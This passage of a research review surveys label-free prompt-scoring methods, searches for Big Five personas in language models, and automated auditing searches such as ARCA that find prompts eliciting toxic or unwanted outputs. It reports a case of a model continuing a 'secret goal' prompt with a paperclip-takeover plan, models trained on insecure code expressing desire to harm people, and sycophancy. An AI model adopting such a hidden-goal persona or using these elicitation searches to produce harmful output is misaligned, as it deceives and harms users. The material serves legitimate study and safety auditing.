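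The researchers also compared mutual information with the usual method of selecting prompts by their accuracy on a few labelled examples. When both methods used the same handful of questions, selecting by mutual information gave better prompts on average, even though it ignored the labels. Selecting by accuracy often did better with more examples. This gives the view practical support, because a researcher with five labelled questions may find a better prompt by ignoring the labels.

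Mutual information also fails to measure accuracy. If prompt B made the model swap "yes" and "no", so that every answer was wrong, its score would still be 0.53 bits. The score also tends to be higher when the model's answers are evenly mixed, even if the right answers are not. Suppose 90% of the right answers are "yes", and a third prompt leads the model to give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on every question. Its mutual information is 0.41 bits, less than prompt B's, although B's even mix of answers must now be wrong on at least 40% of the questions.

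Yang, Kim and colleagues excluded highly uneven datasets from their comparison, partly so that a method that had collapsed onto one label wouldn't look good by chance. They found that the existing scores all correspond roughly to parts of the mutual information formula. Two results favour confidence. A score that chooses the prompt with the highest entropy per question, and so the least confident one, did no better than picking an average prompt, while a score that chooses the most confident prompt separately for each question was among the best on datasets with balanced labels. Mutual information did best on moderately uneven datasets, and no score was best on every dataset. Combining features of several scores raised the performance of the chosen prompts from 87.8% to 95.0% of what the best available prompts achieved.

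All these studies used the score to choose from a fixed list of sensible prompts. A search that keeps writing new prompts to raise the score has many more chances to find one that raises it for the wrong reason.

### Tuning a prompt to a single image

It takes several questions to see that a model always gives the same answer, so mutual information between questions and answers can't be measured on one question. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) wanted to adapt a prompt to each test image separately. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and turns the similarities into probabilities.

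For each image, the method does the following:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image, which with the original gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a", and keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy. Many of the others may have lost the object in the cropping.
3. Average the class probabilities over the remaining views and calculate the entropy of that average.
4. Take one gradient step to lower this entropy, changing only the embeddings of the prompt's four tokens.
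5. Classify the image with the new prompt.

The result is a soft prompt. The third step matters because averaging penalises disagreement between views. Suppose there are two views and two classes. If CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for both views, the entropy of the average is 0.47 bits. If it gives "dog" 0.9 for one view and "wolf" 0.9 for the other, the average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit.

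The arithmetic is the same as for prompts A and B, but the preference is reversed. Sorensen and colleagues want answers that differ between questions, while Shu and colleagues want the same answer for every view of one picture.

Tuning raised the average accuracy of one version of CLIP from 57.2% to 60.8% on four variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The variants include sketches, artworks, and a set of photographs chosen because an older model had misclassified them. On those photographs, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.8%. The gain was smaller on ten other datasets, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 65.1%. Averaging over 80 hand-written prompts achieved part of these gains without any tuning, giving 59.4% on the ImageNet variants and 64.6% on the other datasets.

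The objective doesn't prevent confidently wrong answers. A prompt that made CLIP confidently label every view of every image as a dog would bring the entropy close to zero. The main protection is that, for each image, the method starts from a sensible prompt and takes only one small step. A second step added 0.4 points, and further steps brought no significant gain.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lists minimising entropy among the core techniques the field took from earlier image models. But tuning the prompt may not be the best way to use this technique. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) reports that a method that combines the views without changing the prompt is more accurate and much faster. Lowering entropy can also damage calibration, and *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective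 from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) re-examines the objective for that reason.

### Agreement among samples

GLaPE scores a prompt by how much the model's sampled answers to the same question agree, so it needs only those answers. A prompt's basic score is its average agreement over all the questions, with ten answers sampled for each.

Agreement alone overrates prompts that lead to the same wrong answer every time. To correct for this, GLaPE compares prompts with each other. For each question, it takes each prompt's agreement c, as a percentage, and looks for adjusted scores f that minimise

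½ Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² + ½ Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The first sum keeps each prompt's adjusted score close to its agreement. The second pulls the scores of prompts that gave the same answer closer together, counting each pair in both orders.

In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, five prompts address a problem whose answer is 31.

| Prompt | Answer | Agreement | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 100 | 87.9 |
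| 2 | 31 | 70 | 81.8 |
| 3 | 36 | 70 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 40 | 45.7 |
| 5 | 36 | 30 | 44.2 |

Prompts 2 and 3 have the same agreement, but prompt 2 shares its answer with a very consistent prompt, while prompt 3 shares its answer with two inconsistent ones. The adjustment puts prompt 2 more than 30 points ahead. The method therefore assumes that if an answer is wrong, the model will give it inconsistently under at least some of the other prompts.

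The researchers replaced accuracy with this score in OPRO and ran the search for 16 rounds with GPT-3.5, producing eight prompts per round. The prompts it found averaged 70.6% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 70.5% for OPRO with an answer key and 67.7% for "Let's think step by step." On GSM8K, the search found a prompt with 77.7% accuracy when it used the full score and one with 75.1% when it used uncorrected agreement. These results are impressive for a search without any labels, although the model is old and most of the gains are only a few points.

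The score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.88 on one set of arithmetic problems, 0.67 on the much harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and only 0.04 on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The search still improved accuracy on AQuA by more than four points, but the score can hardly have contributed much to that gain. Most of the optimiser's suggestions may have been better than the starting prompt.

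The correlation was also low, at 0.18, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Agreement averaged 95% for right answers and 91% for wrong ones. One question asks whether the singer Iggy Pop was named after his father. GPT-3.5 consistently answered "no", even while explaining that his name was James Newell Osterberg Jr. and his father's was James Newell Osterberg Sr. Comparing prompts can't expose a mistake that nearly all of them lead to.

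The correction doesn't solve the constant-answer problem either. Suppose one prompt makes the model say "yes" to everything, and on some question all the other prompts lead to "no". No other prompt shares the first prompt's answer, so the second sum doesn't affect that prompt, which keeps its agreement of 100. This is unlikely to matter in arithmetic, where few prompts would make a model give the same number every time, but it could matter on yes-or-no questions.

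### The likelihood of wanted outputs

A different way to use the model's probabilities is to choose in advance which output should be likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, score a prompt P by the cross-entropy loss of a wanted output y for an input x,

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, P)

and average it over a set of examples. A lower loss means that the prompt makes the wanted outputs more likely.

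If half the right answers are "yes", prompt A's average loss is 3.33 bits, because it gives every correct "no" a probability of 0.01. Prompt B's loss is 0.15 bits if all its answers are right and 3.32 bits if all are wrong, but its mutual information is the same in both cases.

PMPO needs someone to supply the wanted outputs. Zhao and colleagues generally used up to 50 examples per task, and with only one example the method tends to overfit. For open-ended tasks, it can use pairs of outputs in which one is better, and it then favours prompts that widen the gap between their log-probabilities.

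PMPO also uses the loss to guide its search. The model marks up to five parts of the prompt that could be removed, and PMPO measures how the loss changes without each one. If the loss falls when a part is removed, that part was probably making the prompt worse. PMPO then gives the model this analysis and the three examples with the highest loss, and the model writes four new prompts for each example. PMPO keeps the best candidate if it improves on the current prompt.

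Scoring takes little compute because the model processes each wanted output in a single pass, without generating an answer. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks, PMPO's prompts gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B an average accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 78.0% for EvoPrompt and 77.0% for OPRO. On GSM8K, its lead over the next best methods was 0.1 percentage points, or about one question. These results show that the probabilities a model assigns to wanted outputs can be used to rank prompts well, but they don't show that its confidence in its own answers can be used the same way.

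### UCPOF and the first token

*How Confident Is the First Token?* (Chen, Ju and Qi, March 2026) returns to entropy and tries to correct it for how common each answer is. Its system, UCPOF, is for classification, where the first token of the output often determines the model's label. The paper proposes the "First-Token Confidence Hypothesis", that a sharply peaked distribution for this token is an early sign of confidence in the whole answer.

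Their uncertainty score is

U = log₁₀(H(1 − P)² + ε)

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the 50 most likely first tokens, and P is the predicted label's share of the labelled data. The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and keeps the logarithm finite when H is zero. A lower U means less uncertainty.

Suppose H is 0.5 for two predictions. If the first is a common label with P = 0.6, then H(1 − P)² is 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.08, and U is about −1.10. If the second is a rare label with P = 0.05, the product is 0.5 × 0.9025, or 0.45, and U is about −0.35. The formula rates the common label as safer even though the entropy is the same. To match the common label's score, the rare label would need an entropy of about 0.09 bits.

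The formula doesn't separate confidence that comes from prior habits from certainty that comes from the input, though Chen and colleagues say it does. If a model has learned to favour the common label regardless of the input, the formula assigns lower uncertainty when the model gives that label, which is the case the score should catch. Finding out whether the input made a difference would require comparing the answer with the model's answers to other inputs, or to no input. Mutual information uses the first comparison, while U uses one prediction and a fixed frequency.

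The formula also takes its prior, P, from label counts in the task's data, which can differ from the habits the model learned in pre-training. If all the labels are equally common, (1 − P)² is the same for every prediction, and U ranks predictions almost exactly as entropy does.

A better justification for the formula is that rare labels are more often mistakes, so they need stronger evidence. That would help in deciding which answers to check, and Chen and colleagues found that including P usually helped separate right predictions from wrong ones.

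UCPOF uses the score twice. It first builds a prompt from a few randomly chosen labelled examples and runs the model on the rest of the labelled data. From the examples the model classifies correctly, it picks those with the lowest U, typically four to eight, for the final prompt. This needs labels to check the predictions and to calculate P. Chen and colleagues say the adjustment keeps common labels from dominating the selection, but it lowers U for common labels, so it should favour them.

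The second use is at run time. UCPOF sets a threshold on U that would have caught 90% of the errors on the labelled data. If a new prediction's U exceeds the threshold, the system retrieves the most similar labelled examples, tells the model that its first answer may be wrong, and asks again.

With Qwen2.5-7B, UCPOF averaged 78.1% accuracy on six datasets, compared with 72.1% for a prompt with random examples and 72.3% for a system that always retrieved. UCPOF retrieved for only 49% of the questions. Nearly all of its 5.75-point lead over constant retrieval comes from CB, a dataset on whether one statement follows from another, where UCPOF scored 82.1% and constant retrieval 48.2%. These scores fit a test set of 56 questions, the size Yang, Kim and colleagues give for CB's validation set, so the gap amounts to 19 questions. On the other five datasets, UCPOF averaged 77.3% and constant retrieval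 77.2%.

For Llama-3-8B, the paper reports an average of 73.83% for constant retrieval, below UCPOF's 76.00%. But the six results in the same row average 77.17%, which puts constant retrieval ahead. UCPOF's more convincing benefit is that it avoids about half the retrievals with little change in accuracy on most datasets.

Choosing the examples in a prompt by the model's uncertainty tests this view more directly. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 73.8% with the lowest-uncertainty examples, 72.1% with random examples and 70.5% with the highest-uncertainty examples. This order fits the view, although the highest-uncertainty examples did best on two of the six datasets. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest-uncertainty examples did about as well as random ones, at 74.7% and 74.8%.

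## The view that search brings out traits the model already has

A language model learns from text written by and about many people, and to predict that text it has to learn how different characters behave. Some researchers think a trait search finds wording that makes one of these characters, such as a neurotic or extraverted one, the most likely speaker, without adding anything to the model.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a detailed version of this idea, which they credit to earlier writers. They argue that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, teaches it to simulate real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. In their account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. Researchers could get a rudimentary assistant without this later training by showing a pre-trained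 model fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful. The examples made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

If c stands for a character, one can write the idea as

p(y | x, Q) = Σ p(c | x, Q) p(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over all the characters, and the prompt Q affects only how likely each one is. Suppose an anxious character gives the worried answer to a question 90% of the time, and all the others give it 10% of the time. If the anxious character has a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, the model gives the worried answer 14% of the time. A prompt that raises this probability to 0.95 raises the figure to 86%, although every character behaves as before.

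Some of the evidence comes from experiments, cited by Marks and colleagues, on models' internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. The features were strongly active on training text in which people showed those traits, and the Assistant showed the same traits when researchers activated the features artificially. Other evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code, which also began to express a desire to harm people, perhaps because someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This suggests that models learn traits together, as parts of a character, though it doesn't show that a prompt search selects them together.

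Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. One of their examples also shows that a model can "already have" a trait in two senses: it can imitate a character with that trait, or the Assistant itself can have it. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this goal. The example shows that the model can imitate a character who wants paperclips, but not that the Assistant wants them. Similarly, a search that finds a neurotic persona shows only that the model can imitate a neurotic person.

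### Searching for a persona

Dai and colleagues used OPRO to search for personas that express each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They call the system Profile-LLM and, in their abstract, also PersonaPulse. Each persona is a short form that lists a career, personality, values, hobbies and typical behaviour. At each step, the optimiser model receives the three best personas so far with their scores, along with three sample situations, and writes eight new personas. It is told not to name the trait. The sample situations are open-ended so that the optimiser can't exploit the real test's multiple-choice format.

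The real test is TRAIT, a benchmark of 8,000 questions on eight traits, of which the researchers used the 5,000 on the Big Five. Each question describes a situation and offers four actions, two typical of people who are high in the trait and two typical of people who are low in it. One question asks how to spend time at a country fair. Two options are to talk to the artists or join a craft workshop, and the other two are to try the most popular food stalls or watch the main stage. (This question is apparently about openness.)

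Let D be the set of questions for a trait, A the questions on which the model picks a high-trait action, and B those on which it does so after a paraphrase. Then

consistency = |A ∩ B| / |A|

score = |A ∩ B| / |D|

If the model picks a high-trait action on 80 of 100 questions, and again on the paraphrases of 72 of those, its consistency is 0.9 and its score is 0.72. A model that chose at random would score about 0.25, because it would have an even chance of picking one on each wording.

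The searches for openness, extraversion and neuroticism ran for the full 25 steps. The searches for agreeableness and conscientiousness levelled off early, so the researchers stopped them after 15. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the 800 test questions for each trait. The "description" names the trait and lists its characteristics from a standard questionnaire. The "portrait" is a paragraph that GPT-3.5 wrote from words associated with the trait.

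| Trait | No prompt | Description | Portrait | Persona from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.386 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.615 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| Extraversion | 0.289 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| Agreeableness | 0.512 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Neuroticism | 0.163 | 0.434 | 0.248 | 0.870 |

The persona from the search has the highest score on every trait, but most of its advantage is on neuroticism, where its score is double that of the best fixed prompt. On conscientiousness and agreeableness, it leads by about two questions out of 800.

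Dai and colleagues then gave the model a questionnaire that the search had not used. The model rated 120 statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the results over 15 random orders because the order alone could change the scores. Neuroticism was 2.76 with no prompt, 4.08 with the description, 4.32 with the portrait and 4.55 with the persona. This supports the view, since the persona raised the trait on a test with a different format. But the persona's lead was much smaller than on TRAIT. The portrait did nearly as well on the questionnaire, although it had scored only 0.248 on TRAIT, so a model can describe itself as neurotic and still choose calm actions.

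The personas found for neuroticism are surprising. For each trait, the researchers picked personas at random from three stages of the search and published GPT-4o's one-sentence summary of each. The neuroticism persona from step 16 is a crisis negotiator who ends a hostage situation through "empathy, composure, and strategic communication". The one from step 24 is a young emergency responder who overcomes doubt and averts a disaster. Dai and colleagues argue that the rising danger in these stories intensifies anxiety and self-doubt. But composure under pressure is close to the opposite of neuroticism. People who deal with emergencies may expect things to go wrong, and some of their cautious choices may count as neurotic on TRAIT. If so, the search found a character who scores high without being especially neurotic.

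### Larger and smaller models

If a persona works by describing a kind of person, it should also work on other models that know about that kind of person. The researchers tested the personas from Llama 3.1 8B on seven other models and ran a new search on each. The table shows TRAIT scores averaged over the five traits.

| Model | No prompt | Description | Persona from Llama 3.1 8B | Persona from its own search |
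|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The personas transferred well to every model with at least three billion parameters, including those from other companies, as one would expect if the models had learned about similar characters from similar text. A new search helped Gemma 3 4B, but no search beat the fixed description on the largest model.

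The new searches sometimes underestimated how strongly a model could express a trait. The search on Mistral raised its neuroticism score only from 0.189 with no prompt to 0.233, but the persona found on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.484 when used on Mistral. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a trait.

Neither kind of persona worked on the one-billion-parameter models. Llama 3.2 1B stayed close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and Gemma 3 1B's average fell with every kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues suggest that such small models have no internal representation of personality. To check whether the model was just failing to follow instructions, they told Gemma 3 1B to "Choose the option that shows" the trait. Its extraversion score fell from 0.450 to 0.251, and its neuroticism score from 0.415 to 0.258.

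The researchers conclude that the model doesn't understand personality, but the test can't establish this, because a model that was bad at following instructions would fail in the same way. All five trait scores fell, and those for extraversion and neuroticism ended up near chance, so any added text may have confused the model. An unrelated instruction, such as choosing the longest option, would have helped separate the two explanations.

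In the same paper, the researchers also gave Gemma 3 27B a one-line prompt as a control. The prompt called the model an assistant with a given trait and put "a bit", no modifier or "very" before the trait's name. They used the same TRAIT score as in their transfer tests, so the two sets of results are comparable.

| Trait | "A bit" | No modifier | "Very" | Persona from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
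| Openness | 0.559 | 0.479 | 0.554 | 0.895 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Extraversion | 0.719 | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.795 |
| Agreeableness | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Neuroticism | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.986 |

For neuroticism, the trait on which the search had helped most, a one-line prompt with "very" added scored 0.973 and the persona scored 0.986, a difference of about ten questions out of 800. On extraversion, the prompt with "very" scored higher than the persona. Openness is the exception, perhaps because the word has other meanings, but the questionnaire description scored 0.850 on that trait without any search.

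These results are good evidence that Gemma 3 27B had already learned how neurotic people behave, since a one-line prompt was enough to produce that behaviour. They are also evidence that search is unnecessary for a large model. Search seems more valuable on Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers don't report results for one-line prompts on that model, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 0.434 to 0.870 required search and how much a blunter prompt could have produced.

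### Stopping early to set a trait's strength

For a designer who wants a chatbot to be only moderately extraverted, Dai and colleagues propose stopping the search early. Scores for openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose roughly in a straight line over the 25 steps, so a persona from the middle of the search should express the trait moderately. This doesn't work as well for conscientiousness and agreeableness, which started high and rose quickly before levelling off.

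The straight lines are smoothed averages of the eight personas at each step, and individual personas can differ a lot from the average. It would be safer to save every persona with its score and pick one that scores near the desired level. This doesn't require stopping the search early.

A middling score may also not mean a middling personality, because TRAIT counts how often the model picks a high-trait action, not how extreme the action is. A score of 0.5 could come from a mildly extraverted character or from one who is wildly extraverted half the time. Even when a one-line prompt gave the assistant only "a bit" of neuroticism, it chose the neurotic action on at least 86% of questions. The summaries don't clearly show the extraversion personas becoming more extreme either. They describe a wedding planner at step 6, the host of a masquerade ball at step 16 and the host of a backyard party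 at step 24, who isn't obviously the most extraverted of the three.

A simpler way to set the strength is to write it in the prompt. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, described each trait and gave it a number. They varied one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the other four at 50, and had the model fill in personality questionnaires. Without any search, the correlation between the number and the measured trait was generally above 0.85 for three open models. The method failed in a few cases. With Llama 3 8B and the shortest prompt, the correlation for openness on one questionnaire was −0.24.

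A high correlation shows that the trait rises with the number, but not that it reaches the right level. When Cho and Cheong used the scores of 17 real people, the models' answers were off by about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.0 for random personalities. They also had trouble raising neuroticism in the older model Alpaca 7B, which was less neurotic with any of their prompts than with none. They suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing negative emotions. That may make neuroticism harder to bring out, but it can't make it impossible, given how far Dai and colleagues raised it in Llama.

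### IROTE and the complaint about surface style

A persona could raise a model's questionnaire score by changing only how the model answers questionnaires. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this problem "superficial elicitation" in *IROTE*. They argue that earlier prompts make a model copy the style of a trait, which is enough for multiple-choice questions but not for harder tasks such as writing a story.

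IROTE draws on a psychological theory that people form an identity by reflecting on their experience. It searches for a first-person self-reflection of up to 50 words, with examples of behaviour. One line of its reflection for neuroticism is "I overthink disasters, e.g.: I imagine scenarios like losing my job unexpectedly." This is much more recognisably neurotic than Profile-LLM's crisis negotiator.

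The search tries to find the reflection e that maximises

[Σ I(e; eₖ) − I(e; E)] + β I(v; y | x)

where e₁ to e_K are candidate reflections, E is all of them together, v is the trait, and y is the model's response to a task x. I stands for mutual information, the measure that Sorensen and colleagues used to choose prompts, and β sets the balance between the two parts.

The part in brackets is compactness, which is higher when a reflection keeps what the candidates share. Suppose there are ten candidates for extraversion. All of them mention enjoying company, and one also mentions jazz. If each fact counts as one unit of information, keeping the fact about company adds ten units to the sum and the last term subtracts one, for a gain of nine. Keeping the fact about jazz adds one unit and subtracts one, for a gain of zero. Since the reflection has a length limit, it is better to leave jazz out.

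The second part is evocativeness, which rewards a reflection if one can recognise the trait in the model's responses. IROTE estimates it by adding up

p(y | x, e) log q(v | y, x)

over the sampled responses and averaging over the tasks. Here q is an evaluator's probability that the response shows the trait. A response with q = 0.9 contributes −0.11 times its own probability, and one with q = 0.5 contributes −0.69 times its probability, so the search favours reflections that make recognisable responses likely. In this form, evocativeness is similar to an ordinary trait score. It has no penalty for raising other traits at the same time.

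GPT-4o writes ten starting reflections, and the search then alternates between the two parts for five rounds:

1. For each candidate reflection, the model describes three behaviours that would fit it.
2. The model condenses the current reflection into several versions. IROTE keeps the one that best accounts for the candidates and their behaviours without retaining details that only some of them share.
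3. With that version in the prompt, the model responds six times to each questionnaire item, and the evaluator scores the responses.
4. The model sees the reflections with their scores and writes new candidates. The best becomes the current reflection for the next round.

The calculation is less exact than the formula. The method needs the probability of one text given another, which isn't available for closed models such as GPT-4o. Bai and colleagues instead ask a model for ratings from 0 to 10 and average them over three differently worded requests. One asks how likely the first text is given the second, but another asks how strongly one text supports the other. The average is probably closer to a rating of how similar the texts are in meaning than to a probability.

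The researchers tested IROTE on 20 traits: the Big Five, five moral foundations such as care and loyalty, and ten basic values such as security and power. They searched with one set of questionnaires and tested with three others, plus five tasks:

- answering questions on controversial topics, scored by how often the reasons given express the target value;
- rating tweets for offensiveness, and rating them for racism;
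- completing passages designed to lead the model into violating a moral foundation;
- writing short stories, which GPT-4o marked for the Big Five traits.

EvoPrompt was the strongest competitor overall. For a fair comparison, it started from the same reflections and used the same format, evaluator and number of rounds. The table below averages the individual results after converting each to a 100-point scale on which higher is better. (The paper's own overall averages are higher and don't match its individual results, but they put these three methods in the same order.)

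| Model | Tests | No prompt | EvoPrompt | IROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Questionnaires | 73.9 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tasks | 51.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Questionnaires | 70.0 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks | 55.5 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | Questionnaires | 71.6 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | Tasks | 48.8 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

Prompts from both searches clearly did better than no prompt, and the improvement carried over to tasks that neither search had optimised for. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a prompt that only taught the model to fill in questionnaires shouldn't have changed the stories it wrote.

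The complaint about earlier prompts is less well supported. EvoPrompt raised the task scores by more than the questionnaire scores on all three models, so its effect wasn't confined to questionnaires. IROTE's lead on the tasks was nearly six points with Mistral but less than one with GPT-4o. The complaint better fits Anthology, a method that gives the model an invented life story. With GPT-4o, Anthology raised the score on the moral questionnaire from 7.5 to 9.2 out of 10, but reduced moral violations in the passages only from 66% to 62%. IROTE reduced them to 47% and EvoPrompt to 46%.

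Since EvoPrompt did so well from the same starting point, much of the benefit may come from the self-reflection format or from GPT-4o's first drafts, which the main comparison doesn't include. But Bai and colleagues report that Qwen's scores on the moral tests rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off, so the search contributed something. They don't compare IROTE with a plain instruction to show the trait, which is a serious gap given Dai and colleagues' results with "very".

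Some tasks are also better than others at testing for more than surface style. On controversial topics, a model can score well by mentioning the right value in its reasons. GPT-4o's hedonism score rose from 4% to 59%, perhaps because the reflection included an instruction to savour simple joys. For the tweets, the paper gives the untreated model a single score rather than one for each value, so the marking apparently doesn't depend on which value the researchers wanted. A high score on the tweet task therefore can't show that the model adopted security rather than power.

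Bai and colleagues also tested whether the trait lasted. They put the reflection at the start of a conversation, had Qwen answer ten unrelated exam questions, and gave it a Big Five questionnaire at different points. Its scores fluctuated, but the trait persisted better with IROTE's reflections than with those from EvoPrompt and another competitor. Qwen2.5 7B improved more than the 3B version on all eight tests. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' results for small models and has the same ambiguity, since a smaller model may know less about the traits or may be worse at writing and using reflections.

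### Aiming at a direction inside the model

If the traits are already in the model, a search could aim at the model's internal representation of a trait instead of its answers. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, tried this in order to reduce unwanted traits, including sycophancy. They averaged the model's internal activations over examples that show the trait and subtracted the average over examples that don't. The difference is a vector v that points towards the trait. Their search looks for an eight-token prompt with a high value of

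−(a · v) / |a|

where a is the activation at the prompt's last token, so a high value means that the activation points away from the trait. They also subtract a penalty for improbable text. The search swaps tokens using gradients, like AutoPrompt, but keeps a population of 100 prompts. A second version builds v from 20 internal features that differ most between the two sets of examples.

The sycophancy test offers the model two answers, one of which agrees with the user's stated opinion. The table shows how often each model preferred that answer.

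| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Written by hand | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Search along the sycophancy direction | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Search along a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

In the control, the same search had almost no effect when it aimed at a random direction, so its success depended on something the model already represented.

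It is less clear that the search selected a less sycophantic character. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as ideal because the model then favours neither side, but a model that ignored the question and guessed would also score 50%. The sycophantic answer often had the label (A), and some of the winning prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to copy that letter. Others are hard to interpret as characters, such as one for Llama that reads "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,".

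Some prompts did seem to affect the content of the answers. The version based on internal features made words such as "However" and "But" more likely and direct agreement less likely. But across sycophancy and two other unwanted traits, the two versions averaged error rates of 45.8% and 46.4%, only slightly below the 47.4% from having GPT-4o criticise and rewrite prompts in ordinary language.

Other recent searches optimise personas for purposes besides a single trait. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses written feedback and examples of successful personas to rewrite personas, so that models produce more varied creative work. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolves programs that write personas for simulated customers, which developers use to test AI agents. The first program used general labels such as "terse". The successful programs still included characters such as a distracted commuter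 and a forgetful elder, but they added detailed instructions such as "answer only one requested field at a time". A model can follow such an instruction without having learned any character who behaves that way.

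## The view that search should find the strongest behaviour a user could meet

A safety auditor wants to know whether any user will receive a harmful reply. It matters little whether the reply comes from the Assistant's own character or from one it is imitating, because the user receives the same text. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one reply out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of catching this, while a million conversations would contain about ten such replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. Auditors who hold this view therefore want a search for the inputs that bring the behaviour out, rather than an average over typical questions.

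A behaviour can be rare because few users write the prompts that trigger it, or because the model seldom gives the bad reply even to those prompts. If D(x) is the share of real queries that are x, and p(x) is the probability that a reply to x shows the behaviour, then

rate in use = Σ D(x) p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible queries. A search looks for prompts with a high p(x) and usually provides no information about D(x).

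### Searching for the prompt and the output together

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, treated auditing as an optimisation problem. Its algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o with a high value of φ(x, o), a score that describes the behaviour. If the behaviour is switching from French to English, for example, φ is the sum of a score for how French the prompt is and a score for how English the output is. The pair counts only if the model produces o from x when it always picks the most likely next token.

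This condition has no usable gradient, so ARCA maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ sets how much weight the output's probability receives. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, the pair must meet the condition, because every token in o then has a probability above 0.5 when its turn comes.

Like AutoPrompt, ARCA changes one token at a time, but it can change tokens in the output as well as the prompt. This helps it find rare behaviour, because most small changes to a prompt leave the output as harmless as before, so they give a prompt-only search little guidance. ARCA can set the unwanted output directly and then search for a prompt that leads to it.

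AutoPrompt's gradient estimate doesn't work well for output tokens. It measures how a token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the model was to write that token, so the gradient is zero for the last token. ARCA calculates that likelihood exactly with a forward pass. It estimates the rest by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens instead of using the gradient at the current token. ARCA consistently found more examples of the target behaviours than AutoPrompt did.

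ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic statements about celebrities. It also found French prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, such as "faire affluent lieu versdu", which led to "is of the poor". Prompts that caused failures in GPT-2 often caused similar ones in the larger GPT-3.

Each of these pairs proves that a behaviour exists, and anyone with the model can confirm it by running the prompt. But no French speaker would write "faire affluent lieu versdu", so that pair is poor evidence about what French speakers would see.

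### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA has to run a new search for every behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the searching. Their investigator reads a description of a behaviour and writes prompts in ordinary language that should produce it. Both the investigator and the main target were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

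In the simplest version, the auditor supplies an exact output y and the investigator looks for a prompt x that produces it. This is hard, but the reverse is easy, since getting an output from a prompt only requires running the model. The training takes advantage of this:

1. Run the target on a large set of prompts and record its outputs. The main test used a million passages of web text.
2. Swap each pair, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the output.
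3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each of a set of new outputs, and compare them by log p(y | x). Train it to favour the better prompts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts.
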